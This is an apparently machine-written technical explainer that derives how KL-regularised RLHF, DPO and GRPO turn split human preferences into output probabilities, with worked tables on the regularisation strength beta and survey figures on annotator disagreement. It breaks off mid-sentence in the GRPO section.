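# How KL-regularised RLHF and DPO turn disagreeing preferences into a model's outputs

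## The training objective and what disagreement looks like in the data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model according to people's judgements of its outputs. People compare responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer, and training then makes responses of the preferred kind more probable. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one stage of a longer process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides that process into instruction tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning (RLHF and its relatives), and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Preference fine-tuning deals largely with style and with tastes that are hard to write down. People differ in these, so the training comparisons often contradict one another.

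### From prompt to policy

A language model receives a prompt, x, and writes a response, y, one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response. The model's policy, π(y | x), is the resulting distribution over responses to a prompt. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt that asks the model to suggest a drink. If the model recommends coffee 70% of the time and tea 30%, those two probabilities are its policy for that prompt.

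RLHF has three steps. The best-known version is described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which reports how OpenAI built InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the team trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers written by the contractors. In the second, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The team split each ranking into pairs (nine responses give 36) and used them to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each response a single number, its reward. In the third, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model from step one so that its responses earned high rewards, with a penalty for diverging from the original step-one model, called the reference policy, π_ref.

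The third step maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from the policy. On its own it would push the policy towards giving each prompt its single highest-scoring response, and towards exploiting whatever errors the reward model contains. The second term is the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another: draw responses from π, take the natural logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) for each, and average. The result is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise. The regularisation strength β sets the price of each unit of divergence. (InstructGPT's final models also had a third term, for fit to ordinary pretraining text, but the two-term version is the standard one.)

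Suppose the reference gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and A earns a reward of 1 while B earns 0. Moving to a 90/10 policy raises the average reward by 0.4. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and the penalty is β times this. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.037, much less than the gain in reward. At β = 2 it is 0.74, so the 90/10 policy scores worse than the reference.

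The direction of the divergence also makes the penalty mild when the policy stops producing a response that the reference produces, and severe when it starts producing one that the reference almost never produces. Dropping B altogether gives a divergence of only ln 2, or about 0.69, while giving half the probability to a response that the reference produces one time in a million gives about 6.2, both before multiplying by β.

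Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The best policy for the objective above has an exact formula, which can be rearranged to give the reward of a response as β times the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward in the loss of step two, so that fitting the comparisons trains the policy itself. Training on each comparison raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with both measured against the reference. *TODO* (2024), which extends DPO to tied comparisons, gives the DPO loss in full.

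### Rewards as odds

Nearly everyone fits rewards to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers A to B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). Equivalently, if A wins a share p of comparisons with B, its odds are p / (1 − p), and the model assumes that the logarithm of these odds equals r(A) − r(B). If A wins 80% of comparisons, its odds are 4, and ln 4 is about 1.39, so A's reward must exceed B's by about 1.39. If the split is even, the two rewards are equal. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on differences in reward.

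This is a testable assumption about people. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the reward gaps of Anthropic's models with crowdworkers' choices on held-out pairs. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the formula very well, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. So a reward gap does indicate the odds that people will prefer one response to another, at least for responses like those in the training data.

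### Two ways to get 80/20

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines the p in those odds as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to the other, so p describes a population. Very different populations can share the same p. If everyone leans towards A but wavers, picking it four times out of five, the disagreement is noise around a shared preference. If 80% of people always pick A and 20% always pick B, the disagreement is heterogeneity, meaning that different people have different rewards. When each person answers only once, the expected split is 80 to 20 in both cases, however many people answer.

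*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this in general and adds the possibility that some people have no preference and pick at random because they have to choose on the form. If 60% firmly prefer A and 40% are indifferent, the tally is again 80 to 20. Asking the same person twice distinguishes these populations.

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees |
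|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 80% of the time | 32% | 32% |
| 80% always pick A, 20% always pick B | 32% | 0% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% pick at random | 32% | 20% |

The gap between the two columns measures how much of the disagreement persists. Saravanan and colleagues show that it equals half the variance between people's average answers, with A coded as +1 and B as −1. For the second population, that variance is 0.64 and the gap is 32 points. Repeats don't identify the people who are indifferent, so the form needs a "no preference" option to find them. The argument also assumes that, given a person's tastes, their second answer is independent of their first. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will look more settled than they are.

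Without repeats or some record of who answered what, no statistical method can reliably distinguish two populations that produce the same anonymous answers. Any test for telling them apart is wrong at least half the time on one of them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly shows that, without annotator information, no estimator in a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can consistently recover how much reward gaps vary between users.

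Standard practice still tends to treat disagreement as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. Many prominent projects go further and replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which turns an 80/20 split into 100/0. When people's preferences really do differ, fitting one reward to all of them amounts to deciding how to resolve their disagreement.

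### How often annotators disagree

In the early datasets, annotators disagreed on roughly a quarter of comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that labelers comparing summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced the training data and 77.3% (23% disagreement) among a separate group who did not. Bai and colleagues measured agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers instead, and found about 63% (37% disagreement) on some 320 examples that they suspected were a poor sample. Xiao and colleagues report these two disagreement rates with the labels swapped, giving 37% as the rate between annotators and 23% as the rate between annotators and researchers.

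Newer figures are similar. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) covers 5,651 comparisons of long research reports, with three experts judging each. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time and disagreed about 29% of the time. The disagreement rate depends heavily on how it is counted, since all three experts agreed on only 57.8% of the comparisons and at least one dissented on the other 42%. Agreement beyond chance was highest on law and regulation and lowest on the arts.

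The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on these labels, which seems wrong. If annotators split 80/20 on a pair, two random annotators agree 68% of the time, but a model that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random annotator 80% of the time.

An average disagreement rate also doesn't show how the disagreement is spread across comparisons. Two annotators would disagree 27% of the time if every comparison split 84/16, or if 55% of comparisons split evenly and the rest were unanimous. Predicting what training will do on a particular prompt requires the split on that prompt, but most datasets have only one label per pair.

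### Noise or heterogeneity in practice

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement. They obtained the individual labels behind two datasets and found diverging preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, after setting aside pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. They read samples of these pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Verbosity was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, an underspecified prompt in about a fifth of each, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24% respectively. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes and not from annotators' mistakes. That is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' reading of the examples, and nobody checked whether the annotators would make the same choices again.

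In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called that response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. That is a lot of inconsistency, although the sample is tiny and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response. The study can't be used to fill the other column of the table above, because each participant judged responses to their own past queries, so no two people judged the same pair.

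The summarisation study also points towards noise. Its researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Conformity may explain some of the increase, but much of the disagreement over summaries does not look like a fixed difference in taste.

The best evidence of lasting differences comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each, three of which the researchers had picked to differ in values, such as secular versus traditional. Averaging each person's choices over many prompts removes some of the momentary wavering, and people still differed widely within every country. Ordinary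 datasets may understate these differences. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, so annotators who would have favoured a traditional response usually couldn't choose one.

Filtering can hide disagreement too. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of 40,476 samples, has a weighted kappa of 0.890, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.389 for HelpSteer2 with all its annotations. Better annotation may account for part of the difference. But the public release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with high disagreement, so a high kappa is hard to interpret without knowing what a team discarded. Preference data contains both noise and heterogeneity, and nobody has measured their shares in a major training set.

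### Three things called temperature

Papers on this subject use "temperature" for three separate quantities, and a reader who mixes them up will get wrong answers from the formulas.

One temperature is β, because the formula for the best policy divides the reward by β in an exponent, where physics has temperature. In this report, β is the weight on the KL penalty, so a large β keeps the policy near the reference and a small β favours reward. Some authors use β for the inverse of this weight. Halpern and colleagues put 1/β in front of the KL term, so a β of 10 in their survey is 0.1 here.

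Comparison sharpness, s, measures how reliably people's choices follow their preferences, and it is a property of the people, not the training. If a person values A over B by an amount d, the chance of their picking A is 1 / (1 + e^(−s·d)). With d = 1, a sharpness of 1.39 gives 80% and a sharpness of 5 gives 99.3%. A fitted reward gap measures only the product s·d, because the comparisons can't separate s from d. A gap of 1.39 may therefore come from a strong preference that a person's choices follow erratically or a weak one that they follow reliably.

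Sampling temperature applies only when a trained model generates text. A temperature of 1 leaves each token's distribution as the model computed it, lower values concentrate it on the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. The five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues uses the term in this sense when it refers to sampling "at a temperature of one". Changing the temperature doesn't alter the trained model but does alter how often people see each response, so the probabilities in a policy π are always those at a sampling temperature of 1.

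## Working out the optimal policy from the reference, the preference split and β

For each prompt, exactly one policy maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. It is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. (The prompt stays fixed throughout, so the notation omits x.) To compute it, take the probability that the reference gives each response, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. Responses with high rewards gain probability at the expense of the rest, and a smaller β makes the shift larger. With only two responses, the calculation needs just the reference odds, the share p of comparisons that one response wins, and β.

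### Deriving the formula

The derivation that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give in *Direct Preference Optimization* needs no calculus. Both parts of the objective are averages over responses drawn from π, so they combine into a single average:

E[ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Now take out a factor of −β. Since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

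−β E[ ln( π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. The trouble is that the denominator doesn't sum to 1 over all responses. It sums to Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β), so dividing it by Z produces a proper distribution, which is π*, and leaves a correction term behind:

objective = −β KL(π || π*) + β ln Z

Z depends on the reference, the rewards and β but not on π, so training can't change the second term. The first term reaches its maximum, zero, only when π matches π*, so π* is the best policy and its score is β ln Z.

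Suppose again that the reference gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and that their rewards are 1 and 0. At β = 2, e^(r/β) is 1.65 for A and 1 for B, so the optimal policy chooses A about 62% of the time. The KL-regularised objective is 0.56 for this policy, 0.50 for the unchanged reference and 0.16 for a policy that chooses A 90% of the time. At β = 0.1, the factor for A is e^10, or about 22,000, and the optimal policy chooses A 99.995% of the time.

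The same policy can be derived with calculus. *EXACT* (2026) sets the derivative of the objective to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to 1, which requires r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same for every response. This quantity is a response's reward minus its own share of the penalty. If A's net reward were higher than B's, moving a little probability from B to A would raise the score, so the two must be equal at the optimum. In the β = 2 example, both are 0.56. The objective is strictly concave when β is positive, so this optimum is the only one. According to Rafailov and colleagues, standard RLHF code passes this net reward to the reinforcement learning algorithm.

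The result is older than RLHF. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, used the mathematics of free energy in physics to derive it for a decision-maker who is penalised for departing from habit. (Their β is 1/β here.) *Sequence Tutor* (2016) took the penalised objective from KL control, a branch of control theory, and applied it to a network trained on melodies from 30,000 songs. The network was rewarded for following rules of composition and penalised for straying from what it had learned. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) derived the same exponential formula for reinforcement learning in general, and Rafailov and colleagues credit it along with work from 2007. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that the proof is mathematically the same as the one behind variational inference, a standard way of approximating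 probability distributions. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the identity to a reasoning model's complete attempts at a problem.

### Two responses

Dividing π*(A) by π*(B) cancels Z. This is a great convenience, because Z is a sum over every response that the model could possibly write. What remains is

π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

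Under the Bradley–Terry model, e^(r(A) − r(B)) equals the preference odds p/(1 − p), so

output odds = reference odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The policy's odds are the reference's odds times the people's odds, with the people's odds raised to the power 1/β. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses the logarithmic form, in which the policy's log-odds equal the reference's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β.

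Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the result differently. Their Proposition 3.1 has the optimal policy for RLHF or DPO as

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p^(1/β)

where p is the share of people who prefer y to the alternative. This is the same formula. For A the right-hand side is π_ref(A) × p^(1/β), and for B, whose share is 1 − p, it is π_ref(B) × (1 − p)^(1/β). Dividing one by the other gives the odds formula. The only trap is to use A's share for both responses, which would cancel the preferences out.

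Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, described the optimum as an application of Bayes' rule a year before DPO. The reference is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence for each response, and π* is the posterior. The odds formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio. At β = 1, an 80/20 split counts as one piece of evidence that favours A by 4 to 1, and at β = 0.1 it counts as ten independent pieces of that strength. Ten such pieces would settle most factual questions, but if A and B are coffee and tea, it is much less clear why a lopsided split in taste should count as overwhelming evidence for one of them.

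### Worked numbers

This table gives the probability of the majority response under the optimal policy.

| β | Power on the odds | 80/20 split, 50/50 reference | 80/20 split, 10/90 reference | 51/49 split, 50/50 reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 66.7% | 18.2% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 30.8% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 94.1% | 64% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.9999% | 99.999% | 59.9% |
| 0.01 | 100 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | 98.2% |

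In the 10/90 column, the reference gives the majority response only 10%, so the reference odds are 1/9. The preference odds are 4, and at β = 0.5 they are squared to give 16. Multiplying 1/9 by 16 gives output odds of 16/9, or about 1.78, so the majority response gets 1.78/2.78, or 64%, of the outputs.

If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and β = 0.1, a response that one person in five prefers appears about once in a million outputs. Slocum and colleagues give this example and put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1.

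The shift towards the majority response is much smaller in the 51/49 column at β = 0.1, where that response gets 59.9%. But at β = 0.01 it gets 98.2%, even though the reward gap is only 0.04. Xiao and colleagues use the same split to show that training with no penalty would give the majority response 100%. Halpern and colleagues warn that a small reward gap can shift a large amount of probability in this way.

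So whether a minority response keeps much probability depends on the reward gap relative to β. If the reference gives both responses equal probability, the majority response gets more than 99% once the gap exceeds about 4.6β, because ln 99 is about 4.6. At β = 0.1, any preference split more lopsided than about 61/39 produces this result, and at β = 0.01, a split of 51.2/48.8 is enough.

When the reference favours the minority response, β also determines which response comes out ahead. The two are level when the preference odds, raised to the power 1/β, exactly cancel the reference odds. In the 10/90 example this means 4^(1/β) = 9, so

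β = ln 4 / ln 9 = 0.63

The response that 80% of people prefer is the model's most likely response only when β is below 0.63. A closer split requires a much smaller β. With the same reference and a 51/49 split, β must be below about 0.018, and at β = 0.1 the model gives the majority response only 14% of the time.

### How the optimum behaves

As β grows, e^(r/β) approaches 1 for every response and the optimum approaches the reference, whatever people prefer. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward. Ortega and Braun interpret the first extreme as an agent with no resources for deliberation, who acts on habit, and the second as a perfectly rational agent. As β falls from infinity to zero, the best attainable score, β ln Z, rises from the reference's average reward to the maximum reward.

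If two responses tie for the highest reward, any positive β, however small, makes the optimal policy keep the ratio of their probabilities in the reference. Without a penalty, every way of dividing the probability between them is optimal.

This holds whenever two responses have equal rewards. If people split 50/50 between two responses and the reference splits 10/90, the preference odds are 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1. The output is therefore 10/90 at every β, so the reference alone determines what the model does on the questions where people are most divided.

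*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) contrasts KL-regularised reinforcement learning with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen a correct answer teaches the original. The optimum of self-distillation can widen the gap in probability between two equally correct answers. In a toy problem with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm kept both regions whenever β was above zero, while self-distillation collapsed onto one region at every β.

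Because the ratio between equally rewarded responses doesn't change, the two-response formula also works for groups. A model can recommend coffee in thousands of wordings. If they all earn one reward and all the tea recommendations earn another, the odds formula holds with each group's total probability in place of a single response's. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) groups responses by reward level in this way. If rewards vary within a group, the group's weight depends on the average of e^(r/β) over its wordings, and at a small β the best-rewarded wordings dominate that average.

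At β = 1 with an even reference, the output matches the preference split exactly, so it is proportional output. But β = 1 is special only because a Bradley–Terry reward is measured in log-odds. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* notes that the optimum depends on β relative to the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward after fitting therefore has the same effect as doubling β. With an 80/20 split and an even reference, β = 1 would then produce the majority's preferred answer 66.7% of the time instead of 80%. A reported value of β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy.

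The same paper covers training in several rounds, where the result of each round is the reference for the next. If the rewards stay the same, m rounds at a given β have the same optimum as one round at β/m. Starting from 50/50 with an 80/20 preference split, the first round at β = 1 gives 80% and the second gives 94.1%, the table's figure for β = 0.5.

A response with zero probability in the reference keeps zero probability at the optimum, however much people like it, because the formula multiplies the reference probability. Language models give every token some probability, so exact zeros don't normally arise. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every response some probability, the optimum does too, and concludes that KL regularisation prevents collapse onto a few outputs. That conclusion is correct only in the literal sense, since a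 response that appears once in a million outputs still has non-zero probability.

A small β can also make a response likely even if it is very rare under the reference. Suppose the response that 80% prefer has reference odds of one in a million. At β = 0.5, its probability under the optimal policy is 0.0016%. At β = 0.1, its odds are multiplied by 4^10, or about 1.05 million, and its probability rises to 51%.

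Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty protects minority responses or suppresses them. Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the variety of the original model's outputs. Slocum and colleagues blame it for the loss of variety, and Xiao and colleagues also trace the bias to it. The formula supports Korbak and colleagues on the effect of strengthening the penalty. When the reference gives both responses equal probability, a larger β always leaves more probability for the minority response, and removing the penalty leaves none.

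The critics are right, however, that β determines both how sharply the policy responds to preferences and how much the reference matters relative to them. At β = 1, preferences enter in exact proportion, but the reference also enters at full weight. If the reference gives one response 10% and the other 90%, the first gets only 30.8% under the optimal policy, even when 80% of people prefer it. Lowering β reduces the influence of the reference only by exaggerating the majority's lead.

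### More than two responses

Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey that asks for the best way to reduce income inequality, with four possible answers. For several responses the rule becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (share of people who rank y first)^(1/β)

With an even reference, their survey gives these policies:

| Answer | Survey share (also the policy at β = 1) | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
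| Raise the minimum wage | 55% | 39.2% | 80.7% | 99.996% |
| Expand education and job training | 20% | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.004% |
| Introduce a universal basic income | 15% | 20.5% | 6.0% | 0.0002% |
| Lower taxes on the wealthy | 10% | 16.7% | 2.7% | 0.000004% |

For the β = 0.5 column, square each share (0.3025, 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.01) and divide by the total, 0.375.

The leading answer has only 55% support but makes up nearly all of the model's outputs at β = 0.1. In a two-way contest, a 55/45 split at the same β would give it 88%. It gets more here because the other 45% of people divide their support among three answers, and its share depends on its odds against each rival separately. Its odds against the strongest rival are 55 to 20, which become about 25,000 to 1 when raised to the tenth power.

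This version of the rule needs a stronger assumption than the two-response version. Preferences must follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. Under this model, the share of people who rank a response first is that response's e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all the responses. The same rewards must also predict every head-to-head comparison, so in the survey, the minimum wage would have to beat job training in 55/75, or 73%, of direct comparisons.

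Real opinion may not look like that. If everyone who favours another answer ranks the minimum wage last, the minimum wage wins only 55% of its comparisons with job training. Slocum and colleagues also note that no set of rewards can fit some patterns, such as a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In such cases the general formula still gives the optimal policy for whatever rewards a team has fitted, but first-choice shares no longer determine those rewards.

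### What the formula assumes

All these percentages describe the optimal policy for the objective. A trained model has that policy only if its network can represent it, training reaches it, and the fitted reward matches people's preferences.

The derivation lets π be any distribution, chosen separately for each prompt. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so changing its behaviour on one can change its behaviour on others. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a network may be unable to express the target distribution. Xiao and colleagues explicitly assume that the model is sufficiently expressive and that the objective is maximised exactly.

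When the optimum is extreme, the training objective rewards a policy very little for matching it exactly. From the derivation, a policy π scores β KL(π || π*) below the optimum π*, so at a small β even a policy far from π* can score almost as well. Take the 80/20 split with an even reference and β = 0.1, and set B's reward to zero. The optimum gives A 99.9999% and scores 1.317. A policy that gives A 99% scores 1.309, about 0.6% lower, yet it produces B roughly 10,000 times as often. It is therefore reasonable to predict that a trained model will nearly always choose A, but not to rely on the exact figure of 99.9999%.

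The remaining assumption is that the reward gap equals the log-odds of people's actual choices. A flexible reward model with enough data would satisfy this for two responses, because the usual loss for fitting rewards is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true shares. However, any error in the gap is also divided by β, so an error of ε multiplies the output odds by e^(ε/β). Suppose a team estimates a 51/49 split from 400 comparisons. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points, or about 0.1 in the reward gap. At β = 0.01, an error of that size against the majority response cuts its probability from 98.2% to about 0.2%.

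## Choosing the regularisation strength

A team has to fix β before training starts, and this one number determines how deterministic the model is on every prompt where people disagree. The odds formula can be solved for it. If the reference gives two responses equal probability and a share p of people prefer A, the optimal policy produces A with probability q when

β = ln(p / (1 − p)) / ln(q / (1 − q))

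Suppose a team wants a response with 80% support to make up 95% of the outputs. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, β must be ln 4 / ln 19, or about 0.47. The same β applies to every other prompt, so a response with 60% support gets 70% of the outputs and one with 95% support gets 99.8%. If the reference probabilities aren't equal, subtract the logarithm of the reference odds for the preferred response from the denominator. For example, if the reference gives that response a probability of 10%, the same target requires a β of about 0.27.

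### The scale of the rewards

This calculation assumes that reward gaps equal the log-odds of people's choices. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that only the ratio of reward to β matters. If the team in the example doubled its rewards and left β at 0.47, the odds of the response with 80% support would therefore rise from 19:1 to 361:1, and its share of the outputs from 95% to 99.7%.

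Published values of β are hard to compare for this reason. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tried values from 0.01 to 0.3 for ordinary DPO, but from 0.3 to 3 for a version with normalised rewards. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) used a β of 5, but its loss divides β by the length of the response. For a response of 250 tokens, the multiplier is therefore 0.02, an ordinary value for DPO.

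DPO's β also depends on the annotators. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, separates the weight on the KL penalty, λ, from the sharpness of the annotators' comparisons, s, which is the reciprocal of their noise scale. β is the product λ × s. Only this product can be inferred from the comparisons, so a change in β could reflect a different penalty weight or different annotators.

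For example, suppose people value A over B by 1 unit and a team wants a λ of 0.1 on that scale. The optimal odds for A are then e^10, however erratic the annotators are. Annotators with a sharpness of 1.39 pick A 80% of the time, and the team needs a β of 0.139 to get those odds from their data. With annotators whose sharpness is 5, who pick A 99.3% of the time, it needs a β of 0.5. If the team uses a β of 0.1 for both groups, it gets odds of e^13.9 from the erratic annotators and e^50 from the careful ones. So hiring more careful annotators makes the policy more extreme at the same β, even though nobody's preferences have become stronger.

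### How β changes the training steps in DPO

In DPO, β also affects how fast the model learns. Training raises a margin, Δ, which is log(π/π_ref) for the preferred response minus log(π/π_ref) for the other one. As Δ increases, the loss falls at a rate of β / (1 + e^(βΔ)), which is β/2 at the start of training. Halving β thus halves the first step towards the optimum, even though it also moves the optimum further from the reference.

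Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3 with plain gradient descent, changing β and keeping the learning rate fixed. Lowering β moved the model further from the reference only up to a point. The KL divergence rose from 0.019 per token at β = 0.2 to 0.54 at 0.01 and 1.00 at 0.0025, then fell to 0.35 at 0.001 and 0.04 at 0.0005. According to Kruzhilov, training effectively stops once the slope drops below some tolerance, which depends on the noise in the updates and the length of the run, and at a very small β the slope is below that tolerance from the beginning. At β = 0.001, a comparison that splits 80/20 has an optimal margin of ln 4 / β = 1,386, but the average margin in those runs was only 28.

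This matters less for typical DPO runs, which use the AdamW optimiser. AdamW divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels the extra factor of β. Kruzhilov estimates that the cancellation is nearly complete for β between 0.01 and 0.2. It fails at extremely small values. With AdamW on the UltraFeedback dataset, models trained at a β of one in a million or less barely moved from the reference, while a model trained at 0.001 clearly learned.

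DPO losses at different values of β can't be compared, because the loss depends only on the product of β and the margin. Kruzhilov trained one model on UltraFeedback at β = 0.01 and another at β = 0.02 with half the learning rate. From the end of the first epoch onward, their validation losses differed by at most 0.005. Yet the first model's KL divergence from the reference was about three times the second's, and their win rates on a chat benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points. A similar pair trained on HelpSteer3 differed tenfold in KL divergence. The match in losses is only approximate, and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data the losses visibly differed.

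Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant, which leaves the optimum unchanged and lets a team tune β and the learning rate separately. The evidence comes from models of at most 4 billion parameters, trained by updating only a small set of added weights.

### Values used for DPO

Slocum and colleagues' range of 0.01 to 0.1 still covers much current practice. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) used 0.1 in a standard pipeline. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found 0.2 best for recognising paraphrases, though the differences were modest.

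Well-known open models had been trained with a regularisation strength of 0.1, and Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether this was too large. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using GPT-4's scores to decide which response in each pair was better. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to its own, correcting for length.

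| β | Mistral 7B win rate | Tulu 2 7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 7.57% | 8.50% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 9.38% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 9.96% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 10.46% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 7.86% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | Degenerate output |

The best regularisation strengths were five to ten times smaller than the customary value, but they could not go much lower without hurting performance. Lowering the strength from 0.02 to 0.01 cut Tulu 2's score by a quarter.

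Liu and colleagues also measured how often the policy gave the better response in a pair the higher probability. For Mistral, this was 43.5% before training, 49.5% at β = 0.1 and 70.4% at β = 0.005. The odds formula predicts this pattern, because when the reference favours the less preferred response, only a small enough β reverses the order.

Later work casts doubt on any general recommendation. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of β and learning rate. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons between them. The worst combinations left the model worse than when it started.

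On the Dolci-Instruct-DPO dataset, a β of 0.01 gave the best overall score at every model size. It was also the smallest value tried, so the true optimum may be lower. The result did not carry over to UltraFeedback. There, at 8 and 14 billion parameters, the combination that did best on Dolci was the worst of the nine that the researchers tried on both datasets. Picking the combination with the lowest validation loss also worked badly, giving scores that were on average about halfway between the best and worst. Kruzhilov's result helps explain this, although validation loss was unreliable even among runs with the same β.

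Mahadik and colleagues recommend tuning β and the learning rate together on the model and dataset to be used, with runs stopped at 20–30% of training to narrow the options. They trained each combination only once, so some of the differences in their results may be due to chance.

None of these benchmarks measures whether the model still produces the response a minority prefers. When a judge compares single answers, variety across answers doesn't improve the score. A β chosen using these benchmarks may be best for winning such comparisons, but it isn't evidence about how to treat disagreement.

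### GRPO and the size of the majority

Many teams now use Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Doubling every reward therefore has no effect on training, so rescaling the rewards is no longer equivalent to changing β.

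*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) works out the policies at which GRPO settles, ignoring clipping, which limits the size of each update. The usual exponential formula doesn't apply to these policies, partly because of GRPO's normalisation and partly because of its penalty. The penalty is meant to estimate KL(π || π_ref), but its gradient is that of KL(π_ref || π), which becomes very large when the policy stops producing something that the reference produces.

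For a question with two answers and groups of two, the normalised rewards are simply +1 for the better response and −1 for the other. Let γ be the share of comparisons that A wins minus the share it loses, and let ρ be A's probability under the reference. If γ is positive, the policy gives A the probability

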